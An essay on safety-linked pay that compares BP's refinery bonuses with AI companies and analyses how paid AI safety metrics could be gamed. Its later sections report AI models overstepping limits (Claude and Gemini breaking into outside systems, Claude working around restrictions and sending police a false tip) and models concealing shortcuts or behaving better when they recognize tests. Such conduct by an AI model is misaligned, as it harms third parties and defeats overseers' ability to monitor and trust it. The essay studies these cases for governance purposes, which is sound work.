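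This approach has an advantage because the events that matter most are hard to hide. But disasters are so rare that a manager who neglected a plant would usually still be paid. A retired manager might also lose money because of a successor's mistake. Irwin and Colton doubted that such a scheme would work in a modern company.

BP made some of its executives' deferred bonus shares depend on three years of safety and environmental performance, according to its pay report (BP, 2014).

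Some people would drop safety bonuses. SHP (2022), a British health and safety magazine, discussed interviews with leaders and employees in high-hazard industries who felt that linking pay to safety results did not improve safety and could harm it. The article suggested that companies keep the bonuses because they give an appearance of control, and because companies may hit their yearly targets only by discouraging reports. But dropping the safety bonus while keeping large rewards for profit would repeat the imbalance that Maslen and Hopkins warn about.

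### BP's executive bonus today

The bonus plan in BP's latest annual report is very different from the one at Texas City. BP (2025) no longer uses the recordable injury rate in the bonus formula for its top executives. Process safety counted for 15 percent of the 2025 bonus, split equally between Tier 1 and Tier 2 events. Carbon emissions counted for another 15 percent, equipment reliability and availability for 15 percent, cash flow for 30 percent and cost reductions for 25 percent.

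Each measure earns a score from zero to two. For Tier 1, nine events in the year earned zero, six earned one, and four earned two. BP had five Tier 1 events. It also had 22 Tier 2 events, and 27 or fewer earned the top score.

Safety mattered more to the bonus than the weights alone suggest. Going from six Tier 1 events to five added as much as cutting costs by a further $240 million, or about £42,000 for an executive with a salary of £1 million. But the incentive disappeared outside the range of the targets, so after nine events, a tenth did not reduce the bonus under the formula, however serious it was.

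Chance also had a large effect on the score. If Tier 1 events happened at random, at an average of six a year, BP would earn the top score in 29 percent of years and nothing in 15 percent, with no change in its underlying safety.

For 2026, BP combined Tier 1 and Tier 2 events into one count because Tier 1 events had become too few for a robust target of their own. A larger count varies less by chance, and managers no longer gain from having an event reclassified from Tier 1 to Tier 2. But a major fire now counts the same as a modest gas leak. In 2025, 22 of the 27 events were in Tier 2, so executives could do well on the new measure mainly by preventing the smaller events.

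BP also removed emissions from the 2026 bonus and gave more weight to financial measures. Cost reductions now count for 30 percent, twice as much as process safety, and cash flow for 35 percent. Postponing maintenance can improve cash flow in the short term, as it did at Texas City. The 20 percent for reliability and availability discourages this, but postponed maintenance lowers that score only once equipment starts to fail.

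There is little evidence that the bonus has made BP safer. BP's combined Tier 1 and Tier 2 events fell from 38 in 2024 to 27 in 2025, but the more serious Tier 1 events rose from three to five. The target is also based on a count rather than a rate, so selling a refinery could lower the count without making any plant safer.

Outside the formula, BP's pay committee can cancel awards that executives haven't yet received ("malus") or take back money already paid ("clawback"). A material safety or environmental failure can trigger either, generally for three years after an award vests. BP also pays between a third and a half of the annual bonus in shares that executives don't receive for three years, which makes that part easier to cancel. The committee used neither power in the previous financial year. Both depend on directors being willing to act against colleagues, and "material" is vague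 enough that directors can often decide a failure doesn't qualify.

Since 2024 BP has had a separate policy for deaths at work. Four people died in 2025. For one of them, a contractor making repairs at BP's Thorntons business, the committee lowered the bonus score from 1.63 to 1.59, which cut payouts by about 2.5 percent. This is better than at Texas City in 2004, when the bonus rose despite three deaths, but the penalty is small.

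The other three deaths, at the TravelCenters of America chain, did not affect the main bonus. BP had bought the chain in 2023 and excluded it from the group's safety figures for three years while introducing its own safety systems there, although it reduced the chain's local bonuses. A newly bought business may be where executives most need a reason to spend money on safety, even though it may seem unfair to penalize them for hazards they have only just acquired. BP had also acquired Texas City in a merger, after years of cuts to the refinery's maintenance.

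## How AI companies reward safety work and what has been proposed

Frontier AI companies pay much of their employees' compensation in equity (shares, options to buy shares, or promises of shares). The pay terms reported for the heads of Anthropic and SpaceX include no AI safety target. The closest precedent is at Microsoft, where computer security determines a small part of senior executives' bonuses. Proposals to tie pay to safety at AI companies are mostly informal and give little detail.

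### How far equity outweighs salary

Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026 and disclosed what it pays its two top executives, Dario and Daniela Amodei. *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026) reports that each now earns a salary of $1.4 million. The stock and options that each received in February and July 2026 would be worth about $505 million if the offering valued the company at $2 trillion.

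Each of the seven cofounders also holds a stake that would be worth $21 billion to $30 billion, depending on the valuation. A 1 percent fall in Anthropic's value would therefore cost each of them at least $210 million on paper, or 150 times the Amodeis' annual salary. The founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their stock, though the pledges aren't legally binding. The loss on the fifth they would keep would still be at least $42 million each.

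A company's value can easily move that much. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that prediction markets put Anthropic's value about 4 percent lower after news that its growth had slowed in the third quarter of 2026. Delaying a major model to fix a safety problem could plausibly have a similar effect.

Less is public about other employees' equity. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was offering base salaries above $400,000 to compete for staff, and that the company was concerned about what would happen if its employees became extremely rich.

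For most employees, equity is a weak incentive in daily work, because one engineer among thousands can hardly affect the share price. It is a much stronger incentive for the few people who can delay a release. Suppose a safety evaluator has $3 million in shares. If a warning would delay a model and lower the company's value by 5 percent, giving it would cost the evaluator $150,000.

Equity also gives people some reason to be careful, since a disaster could ruin the company. But shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, while much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people outside the company. Employees who sell their shares before a disaster would lose nothing.

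### Looking for safety terms

The Amodeis' new stock units pay out quarterly after Anthropic goes public, as long as the Amodeis still work there. Gerut mentions no safety condition. The filing may still have one, since a news article can leave out minor terms, but a safety condition on awards worth hundreds of millions of dollars would have been newsworthy.

SpaceX, which also develops AI models, went public in June 2026. In the months before, it gave Elon Musk 1.3 billion restricted shares in two awards. Both depend on SpaceX reaching certain market values. One also requires a human colony on Mars, and the other requires data centers in space.

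AI companies' published safety policies don't seem to generally address staff pay. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve companies and identifies nine elements that many of them share, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities and securing them against theft. Staff pay is not one of the nine. All twelve policies include some form of accountability, which METR describes as internal and external oversight. An individual company could still have a rule about pay that the others lack.

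Anthropic treats financial interest as a problem at the top of its governance. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees are meant to be "financially disinterested" and generally choose a majority of the board. The trust is supposed to help the company balance profit against its public purpose. But Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Most of them presumably own equity.

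### Microsoft's security score

In 2024 Microsoft decided to tie part of its senior executives' pay to security, starting with the fiscal year that ended in June 2025. Security here means protecting Microsoft and its customers from hackers, and does not include testing what a model might do. It overlaps with AI safety in one respect, because hackers could steal a dangerous model. Eleven of the twelve policies that METR compared cover that risk.

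Microsoft's *2025 Proxy Statement* (2025), the annual document that companies send to shareholders before they vote, describes the cash bonus of its chief executive, Satya Nadella. Financial targets determined 70 percent of the bonus. Security, culture, and a category covering products, customers and other stakeholders determined 10 percent each. Microsoft made room for security by merging two older categories. The table shows what Nadella would have earned for meeting every target exactly, calculated from the percentages and payouts in the document.

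| Part of Nadella's target pay | Amount | What it depended on |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | $2.5 million | Nothing further |
| Cash bonus, financial part | $5.25 million | Revenue and operating income |
| Cash bonus, security | $0.75 million | Directors' judgment |
| Cash bonus, other two categories | $1.5 million | Directors' judgment |
| Stock award | $50 million | Revenue growth and shareholder return |

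Security therefore made up 1.25 percent of the total. If Microsoft's shareholder return over three years moved from the middle of the S&P 500 to the top fifth, the stock award would grow by half. At target, that increase is $25 million, or 33 times the amount for security.

The security category had no published numerical target. Directors gave Nadella 140 percent out of a possible 200, the lowest of the three scores in the categories they judged. He received $1.05 million for it. A score of zero would have cut his total pay for the year, about $96 million, by roughly 1 percent.

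Microsoft explained the score mainly by describing its efforts. It had put the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to work on its security program, started a program with European governments and helped more than 700 rural hospitals with cybersecurity. It also claimed "quantifiable progress" in all six areas of the security program but did not give the figures alongside the score. It did not mention how many break-ins had occurred or how serious they were.

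Without a numerical target, directors can consider things that a simple count would miss, and executives can't reclassify incidents to meet it. But shareholders can't check whether the 140 percent score was fair, and the directors considered Nadella's evaluation of his own performance. Although the score shows that the directors were satisfied, it doesn't establish that the bonus made Microsoft more secure.

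The next year's results are less clear. Constantin (2026) reported in *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’* that Nadella's pay fell about 6 percent to $90.6 million in fiscal 2026. Constantin attributes a lower cash bonus partly to a 5 percent fall in Xbox content revenue and does not mention security.

### AI goals in other companies' bonuses

Other companies have begun to put AI in their executives' incentive plans, but mostly to encourage its use. Pearl Meyer, a pay consultancy that advises boards on such plans, reviewed the 2026 proxy statements of about 2,500 US public companies and found that only 58, or 2 percent, included AI in executive incentives. Haggerty, who works for the firm, describes the review in *AI in Incentive Plans*, an article on Harvard Law School's corporate governance forum.

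About seven of the 58 companies (12 percent) used an explicit AI metric. Another 60 percent made AI part of a broader goal, such as modernizing the company's technology, and 28 percent considered it when judging individual executives.

One industrial company replaced the environmental, social and governance part of its annual bonus with a measure of how widely it used AI, weighted at about 5 percent. A few plans did mention risk. A financial company's goals covered AI governance as well as adoption, and another organization assessed an executive partly on setting guidelines for AI use and managing the risks.

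Haggerty warns that a target for deploying AI can reward a company for installing tools that nobody uses much. If a board can't measure results credibly, the article suggests relying on judgment for now. Microsoft did roughly this for security. Safety is probably harder to measure than adoption, because a company can count the employees who use a tool but can't count the disasters it has avoided.

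### What people have proposed

In a 2024 online debate, people concerned about AI risk raised several ideas for changing pay at AI companies. The table lists these ideas and two others that follow from safety bonuses in other industries.

| Idea | Who would be paid | For what | Who would measure it | How developed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash instead of equity | Risk evaluators | Their usual work | Nobody needs to | Debated in some detail |
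| No profit-linked equity | All technical and policy staff | Their usual work | Nobody needs to | Suggested briefly |
| Equity that pays only if AI turns out well | Staff | AI that safely brings very large benefits | Not specified | Suggested briefly |
| A large prize for correct warnings | Risk evaluators | A warning later proved right | Not specified | Suggested briefly |
| Bonuses for AI safety targets | Executives or staff | Evaluations finished, for example, or fixes made on time | Not specified | No detailed proposal |
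| Promotion credit | Researchers and engineers | Safety work | Presumably their managers | No detailed proposal |

Nobody appears to have published a full plan for either of the last two. A usable plan would have to specify a measure, its weight, who checks the result, and how the bonus compares with the equity the same people hold. Without these details, one can assess the general idea but not predict how staff would respond.

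The prize for correct warnings would go mainly to people whose warnings the company ignored. If a company fixes the problem it was warned about, the disaster never happens, and the evaluator may be unable to prove that it would have. In the suggested version, evaluators would also receive nothing until they were proved right, so only people with other income could afford the job. Whoever provided that income might influence their judgment.

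Equity that pays only if AI turns out well comes closer to rewarding what people want. But someone would have to decide when AI had safely improved the world, perhaps decades later. Employees would have little reason to value such a distant payment when choosing between jobs.

### Paying risk evaluators in cash

Supporters of the cash proposal want companies to pay only cash to the people who judge whether a model is safe to build or release and who are supposed to raise the alarm if it isn't. A warning would then no longer reduce the value of their pay, whereas the evaluator with $3 million in shares would have lost $150,000 by speaking up.

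The proposal also avoids the main problem with BP's bonus, because a fixed cash salary doesn't depend on a safety metric that someone could manipulate. This follows Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to weaken incentives that compete with unmeasured work.

The most interesting objection is that evaluators should have as much to lose as everyone else. If evaluators who own shares recommend stopping a profitable release, their colleagues can see that they are giving up money and may take the warning more seriously. Evaluators who are paid like their colleagues may also seem more loyal to the company and less like outsiders. Someone replied that a company should decide in advance how to respond to a given level of risk, regardless of how loyal the evaluator seems. The objector agreed in principle but doubted that real companies work so well.

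That person still favored paying evaluators in cash, and the objection seems weaker than the case for the proposal. A costly warning impresses colleagues only if someone gives it, and the cost makes evaluators less likely to do so. The company would also never learn about the evaluators who kept quiet.

Another objection is that AI companies pay in equity because they lack the cash. This would be a serious problem if they had to convert everyone's equity to cash pay, but evaluators are a small group. If a company has 50 evaluators who each earn $900,000 a year, two thirds of it in equity, paying them entirely in cash would cost an extra $30 million a year. Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz.

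Matching the equity's possible future value is harder. The stock and options that the Amodeis received in 2025 were valued at about $13 million in the filing but would be worth about $330 million at a $2 trillion valuation. An evaluator who had taken the same amount in cash would miss that 25-fold gain. If people expect more growth like this, few will want to be evaluators unless the company pays a large premium, and some of the best may choose other jobs.

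The company would also have to decide who counts as an evaluator. A researcher may spend a month testing a model and then return to improving it, and changing the form of pay each time would discourage people from moving between the two kinds of work. Executives make the final decision on many releases, so even if evaluators without equity report honestly, the person they report to might have billions of dollars at stake. METR found that nine of the twelve safety policies include conditions for halting a release. Those commitments depend on both the people who run the tests and the people who decide whether the conditions have been met.

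Paying evaluators in cash instead of shares removes only one source of pressure. They may still own shares from earlier years, want a promotion or fear losing their jobs. A company could require them to sell their old shares, but it would need a separate way to protect their careers.

### The case for paying for safety

The main argument for safety bonuses is that safety work otherwise goes unrewarded. Suppose one of two equally good engineers at an AI company launches a feature that attracts customers, while the other spends the same months finding and repairing a faulty safeguard. If managers promote people for launches and revenue, the first engineer will advance faster, and others will notice. Promotion credit for safety work would address this directly.

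Some testimony suggests that commercial work does take priority over safety. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling advanced AI, resigned in May 2024 and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (CBS News, *OpenAI leader Jan Leike resigns*). More than two years later, *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) quoted industry insiders as saying that the race to lead in AI may be impossible to reconcile with safety. Neither account identifies pay as the cause, and competition would put pressure on a company even if all its employees earned fixed salaries.

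A bonus could also show employees what senior managers care about. The fall in Texas City's closure rate is some evidence that even a small reward can do this, so Microsoft's 1.25 percent may matter more than its size suggests. At an AI company, such a bonus might work best for product and finance managers, who influence release dates and budgets. Maslen and Hopkins heard that a similar arrangement had helped at a company in a hazardous industry.

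### The case against

A safety bonus at an AI company would have to compete with very large amounts of equity. The evaluator who stands to lose $150,000 by raising a problem would recover less than a seventh of that from a $20,000 bonus. For a founder, even a bonus of a year's salary would be trivial. A company could offer more, but a larger bonus would give people a stronger reason to manipulate the measure.

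Bonuses can also weaken the motivation people already have. In a 1999 analysis of 128 experiments, the psychologists Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan found that people who expected a reward for an interesting task generally spent less time on it afterward, when they were free to choose what to do. Praise tended to have the opposite effect. Most of the experiments involved short tasks and small rewards, often with students or children, so the results may not apply to highly paid researchers.

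A field experiment by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini is closer to a workplace penalty. Several Israeli day-care centers introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. More parents then came late, and they kept doing so after the centers dropped the fine. A common explanation is that parents had felt obliged to be on time and came to see the fine as the price of extra care. A product manager who would lose 2 percent of a bonus for skipping a safety evaluation might similarly decide that an early launch is worth losing the money.

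This risk is probably greatest for people who chose safety work because they believe in it. Anthropic's statement of its values, as quoted in Fortune, includes the line "the mission is what we're all here for." Employees who share that view may resent being paid per evaluation, or start doing the evaluations that count toward the bonus instead of the ones they think matter. A bonus may do more good for duller work, such as closing a long list of minor fixes, because there is less enthusiasm to lose.

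But if money can crowd out concern for safety, equity worth many times a person's salary may already be doing so, and leaving safety out of the bonus would then not protect anyone's motivation. This is a reason to reduce the financial stake of people who judge risk rather than add a safety bonus to offset it.

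## How paid safety measures at an AI company could be gamed

Any account of how AI company staff would respond to a safety bonus is a prediction, because there is no detailed plan to examine. The evidence comes partly from refineries and other workplaces and partly from AI companies, which already count incidents, test their models and promise safeguards, apparently without paying bonuses for the results. The table lists five measures that a plan might use.

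| Measure | What the company would count | Closest refinery counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Incident count | Harmful or unauthorized actions by its models in a year | Injuries, leaks and fires |
| Safety evaluation score | Share of test cases in which a model behaves safely | Equipment that passes inspection |
| Problems found by testers | Flaws that staff or outside testers report | Near-miss reports |
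| Safeguard closure rate | Share of promised safeguards marked as finished | Action-item closure rate |
| On-time safety reviews | Share of reviews finished by their deadline | Inspections finished on time |

### Incident counts

The easiest way to lower an incident count would probably be to search less for incidents. An injured refinery worker knows about the injury, but when an AI model breaks into a website during a test, the break-in may go unnoticed, with the only evidence in a transcript, the stored record of what the model wrote and did.

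Anthropic's searches in 2026 show how much an incident count can depend on how hard a company looks. On July 30 the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude, its AI model, had gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests. The scan missed some transcripts, which staff found in August while assembling files for METR, an outside evaluation group. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and an initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

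If Anthropic had promised its safety staff a bonus for a year with no more than three incidents, a wider search after July could only have put that bonus at risk. The staff could have argued against the search without hiding anything, by pointing out that searching hundreds of millions of transcripts is expensive and that the first scan had covered the tests most likely to go wrong.

In October, Anthropic disclosed milder cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had run commands on a server by exploiting a software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on what it could fetch. Anthropic attributed most of these actions to "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it couldn't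 complete a task.

One of the forms belonged to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had assigned Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms. On a page about an unsolved murder, the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the page contained no such description.

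The model sent the tip on July 18. Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on September 28, and told the police nine days after that, on October 7, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Anthropic dates the notification to October 8 and published its report on October 9. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

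A bonus for having few incidents would lengthen this kind of delay. The police had missed the tip, which their system had marked as spam, and learned of it only from Anthropic. If nobody at the company had looked, or someone had looked and kept quiet, the incident would probably never have been counted. The company would also have lost the chance to correct the instructions that allowed it.

Staff could also lower the count by rating incidents as less severe. Anthropic considers the October cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins and says they had "minimal real-world impact." That seems a fair description of a tip that went to a spam folder. But if pay depended on the number of severe incidents, the people rating them would have a reason to classify every borderline case as milder, much as a refinery manager might underestimate a leak close to the reporting threshold.

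Industry's experience suggests penalizing concealment rather than incidents, as the Colorado construction project did, but someone has to be able to discover what staff left out. Bot Mutiny reports that Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a group that works on AI oversight, welcomed Anthropic's disclosure but said it showed the need for "independent, credible, third-party verification".

An outside auditor could also test the search by planting realistic fake incidents among the transcripts. If the auditor plants 50 and staff find 40, the search is probably catching about 80 percent of incidents, so finding 12 real ones would suggest that there are about 15 in total. This test would overstate the catch rate if the planted incidents were easier to spot than real ones. Staff who learned which incidents were fake could also earn credit by finding only those.

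### What the law requires companies to report

Laws in California and the European Union (EU) remove some of these decisions from a company's control. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

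The definition is narrow. It covers death or injury caused by a developer losing control of a model, or by someone stealing or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The only other category is a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, outside tests designed to provoke such deception, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

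Under the EU's AI Act, companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models have to report serious incidents without undue delay. An incident is serious if it leads to death, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to health, property or the environment. A voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed, gives companies between two and 15 days to make a first report, depending on the type of harm. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

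The false police tip almost certainly falls outside both laws. Claude's break-ins at outside organizations probably fall outside California's, because nobody died or got hurt, though the European code's category for cybersecurity breaches might cover some of them. The AI Act also exempts research and testing on models before they go on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. An American refinery has to log a cut that needs stitches, but no law requires AI companies to record comparably minor incidents. A bonus based on such incidents would therefore depend on records that only the company keeps.

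Both sets of deadlines run from the day the company learns of an incident. Had the police tip been reportable in California, Anthropic would have met the deadline comfortably, because it notified the police within about ten days of the discovery. The 72 days before that would not have counted. The laws therefore do more to stop a company from hiding an incident it knows about than to make it search. (The European code does commit signatories to using suitable methods to identify incidents, which leaves them a lot of discretion.)

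California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for companies of this size, while the EU can fine up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's law may have more effect through the reports it makes possible than through its fines. Members of the public can report incidents to the state, and the law bars retaliation against employees who assess critical safety risks if they disclose a serious danger.

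### A penalty on admitted shortcuts

A mistake in one of Google's training runs was close to an experiment on penalizing disclosure. Frontier models typically write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehavior. During training, developers score a model's attempts at tasks, and an automatic process makes high-scoring behavior more likely and low-scoring behavior less likely. Google wanted to penalize a model for taking shortcuts, but it accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning.

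Dragan and Popa (2026) reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that, as a result, shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61 percent, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. Anyone who counted only the openly discussed shortcuts would have thought the model had improved much more than it had. Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

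The finding concerns a model, so the size of the effect can't be used to estimate how many incidents employees would hide. Training adjusted the model directly over many scored attempts, whereas an employee gets a bonus perhaps once a year and may also care about colleagues, the law or the public. Training can also have this result without any fear or intention on the model's part.

The logic of the penalty does apply to employees. Someone who is penalized for what they admit can avoid the penalty by admitting less, which may take less effort than changing their behavior. A company that cuts an engineer's bonus for each incident the engineer reports imposes the same kind of penalty. Google could detect the problem because it had a way to identify shortcuts the model did not mention. An employer would need an equally independent way to identify incidents that staff did not report.

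### Safety evaluation scores

A bonus could instead depend on how safely a new model behaves in tests, for example on how often it refuses to help someone make a weapon. Staff would have a reason to choose tests that the model already does well on, or to train it on questions like those in the tests. They could also run a test several times and report the best result. If a model behaves safely 90 percent of the time and a test has 100 cases, chance typically moves each run's score by about 3 points, so the best of five runs would average more than 93.

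Some safety scores would rise without any safety work. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) estimated the general ability of many language models from ordinary capability tests and compared it with their results on safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Many of the safety scores rose closely with general ability. The paper calls it "safetywashing" to present such gains as progress on safety. A manager whose bonus depended on one of these benchmarks could earn it because the next model was more capable. The models in the study are now far out of date, but a company could use the same comparison to rule out unsuitable benchmarks before tying bonuses to them.

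In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models with the help of 29 experts. They found that many benchmarks were meant to measure loosely defined qualities, and that only 16 percent of the studies used statistical tests to compare models. Without such tests, a board can't tell whether a 3-point gain reflects a safer model or chance.

Models can also behave differently when they detect a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models which of 1,000 records of conversations and tasks came from tests and which came from real use. The best model scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and people scored 0.92. Models have become much more capable since then.

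In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues trained two OpenAI models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. In one model, the rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But after the training, the models were also more likely to remark that they were being tested, and the researchers showed that this awareness itself made covert actions less frequent. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use, although a bonus based on the test results would have paid for all of it.

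Companies still regard this as an open problem. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers test recognition and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical and biological risks.

A model that can recognize a safety test is more like a refinery manager who prepares for a scheduled audit than like a relief valve. To address this, people with no stake in the bonus could write new tests, keep them secret and run them after the model is finished. The tests would also have to resemble real use, which is risky. Claude submitted the false police tip while working on the live internet. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works. That makes the evaluations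 safer to run but may also make them easier for a model to recognize.

### Problems found by testers

Paying testers for each problem they find gives them a reason to search hard, and software companies already pay outsiders in a similar way for reporting security flaws. But testers would probably report many small problems instead of a few important ones. Suppose a tester gets $500 per problem. In a month, the tester could earn $10,000 by writing up 20 slightly different wordings of a known trick for getting past a safeguard, or $500 by discovering one new way for a model to switch off its own monitoring. The company would see the number of reports rise and might conclude that its testing was improving.

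Reporting versions of one trick as separate problems resembles a refinery worker reporting a loose handrail twice to fill a quota of near misses. The company could count all versions of a trick as one problem and have someone outside the team grade each report by severity. Grading is harder than at a refinery, where people broadly agree that a gas leak is worse than a loose handrail. Experts may reasonably disagree about how dangerous it is that a model can mislead its monitor in an artificial test.

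Paying developers when testers find few problems would be worse, because developers could lower the count by giving testers less time or access. Anthropic's experience suggests how much a company might then miss. It found its fourth break-in only because staff were preparing transcripts for METR. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, brought another incident to light by reporting what Claude Mythos 5 had done during the institute's own tests.

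Reports of near misses may be the most useful ones to pay for. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a search of recent internal tests for cases in which a model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The company found no escapes in tests that used its sandbox tools, but it did find that models had made use of various configuration mistakes, none of which led to the compromise of an outside system. These mistakes are like the vapor clouds at Texas City that never ignited. But the company should not pay the people who set up the sandboxes for each mistake they report, because they could earn more by being careless.

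### Closure of promised safeguards

AI companies promise safeguards in their published policies and after incidents. If a bonus depended on the share they finish, the easiest way to raise that share would be to change how the promises are worded. A manager can declare a vague promise such as "improve monitoring of internal agents" finished at almost any time, but not a specific one such as "block all unapproved internet connections from test environments by March 1." Splitting easy promises would also raise the share, because it counts easy and hard promises equally. A company that has kept one easy promise and broken one hard one has a closure rate of 50 percent. If it had split the easy one into five, the rate would be 83 percent for the same work.

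Anthropic's response to the October incidents shows why "finished" can be hard to define. The company said it had built tools that blocked all the described cases in its tests. This is a sensible first check but weak evidence that the tools would block new kinds of cases. The company also said it was moving its internal agents to "centrally managed infrastructure with strong containment." Someone could call this work finished when the last agent has moved, or only after testers have tried and failed to break the containment. A bonus with a year-end deadline would give staff a reason to choose the earlier date.

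A company can also revise a promise before it falls due. Anthropic's August risk report lists changes to its safety policy since the previous report, including updated thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for AI that helps develop new biological or chemical weapons. Companies have good reasons to revise their policies as they learn more, but people about to miss a target tied to their bonuses would have an extra reason to propose a revision. Some promises have little force to begin with. In September 2026, technology leaders, including Anthropic's chief executive, signed an agreement at the White House to police themselves, which President Trump called "morally binding," according to ABC News.

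Texas City's closure rate may have had the same weakness, and the Baker Panel's remedy of having independent people check finished fixes would suit AI companies. A company could also set its list of promises at the start of each year and count a withdrawn promise as broken unless an outside reviewer had approved the change. California's law adds some pressure because large developers must publish a safety framework and can be fined for not following it, but they write the framework themselves and can still promise little.

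### On-time safety reviews

A company could pay reviewers or product managers a bonus when safety reviews finish before their deadlines. These employees could earn the bonus by making reviews shorter or narrower. This is especially harmful because the reviews most likely to run late are those in which someone has found a problem and needs time to investigate it.

Suppose a company reviews 20 models and updates a year, two of which have a serious flaw. A thorough review takes 15 days and catches 80 percent of these flaws, while a quick one takes eight days and catches 30 percent. If the deadline is ten days, quick reviewers are always on time but catch an average of 0.6 flaws a year, while thorough reviewers are always late but catch 1.6. Paying for punctuality would reward the quick reviewers, and the punctuality figures would not show the flaws they had missed.

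Refineries face the same temptation with equipment inspections, but the quality of an inspection is easier to check than that of an AI safety review. If an inspector measures the thickness of a pipe, a colleague can verify the measurement the next day. A safety review often ends in a judgment, such as that a model is unlikely to deceive its users, and two careful reviewers may disagree.

A rule would probably work better than a bonus here. If nobody may release a model until its review is complete, a late review delays the release instead of leaving the model unchecked. Product managers would then press reviewers to hurry, so the company could suspend the deadline whenever a reviewer reports a concern. Outside experts could also repeat a random sample of reviews and compare their findings with the originals.

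### Where the comparison with refineries breaks down

AI incidents have no agreed definition, unlike the injuries in BP's bonus formula, as a case at Google shows. In May 2026, Google's Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test run by Irregular, an outside firm. The test's fictional company had a name that happened to match a real internet domain, and some test environments had internet access by mistake. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Gemini repeatedly tried passwords in one run and used login details found in public repositories in the other two.

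Google made sure the three companies knew, but it did not tell the public until the Wall Street Journal approached it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Google Says Gemini Guessed Its Way Into Three Real Companies' Websites* (2026), Google did not consider the episode "misalignment" (roughly, a model acting against its developer's intentions) because, it said, the model had stopped once it realized the systems were real. Anthropic did call Claude's actions in its four break-ins misaligned, although those had also happened in tests connected to the internet by mistake. The cases may differ, since Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions when Anthropic's researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the target was real. But a bonus based on "misalignment incidents" would have counted all of Anthropic's break-ins and none of Google's.

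Published counts were even more misleading. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reported that Google had been one of the few AI companies not to have disclosed a security lapse. Until September, anyone comparing companies by their disclosures would have ranked Google among the safest, even though Gemini had entered the three companies' systems four months earlier.

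Turning counts into rates doesn't solve the problem. Refineries divide by hours worked, which employers track for payroll and can't easily inflate. An AI company might divide by the number of transcripts it has searched. Anthropic's first scan found three incidents in 141,000 transcripts, or about 21 per million. After a wider search, the total was four in 481 million, or about 0.008 per million. The rate fell more than 2,500-fold even though the number of known incidents rose. Anthropic did not present its results this way, but staff with a target for the rate could meet it by adding millions of harmless transcripts to the search.

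AI companies also lack a stable baseline for incident counts. A refinery runs much the same equipment for decades, but the models in Anthropic's 2026 disclosures included Claude Opus 4.6, Haiku 4.5, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, which differ in what they can do and how people use them. If incidents double from one year to the next, the cause could be more dangerous models, heavier use or a better search for incidents, so a target based on last year's count would be close to arbitrary.

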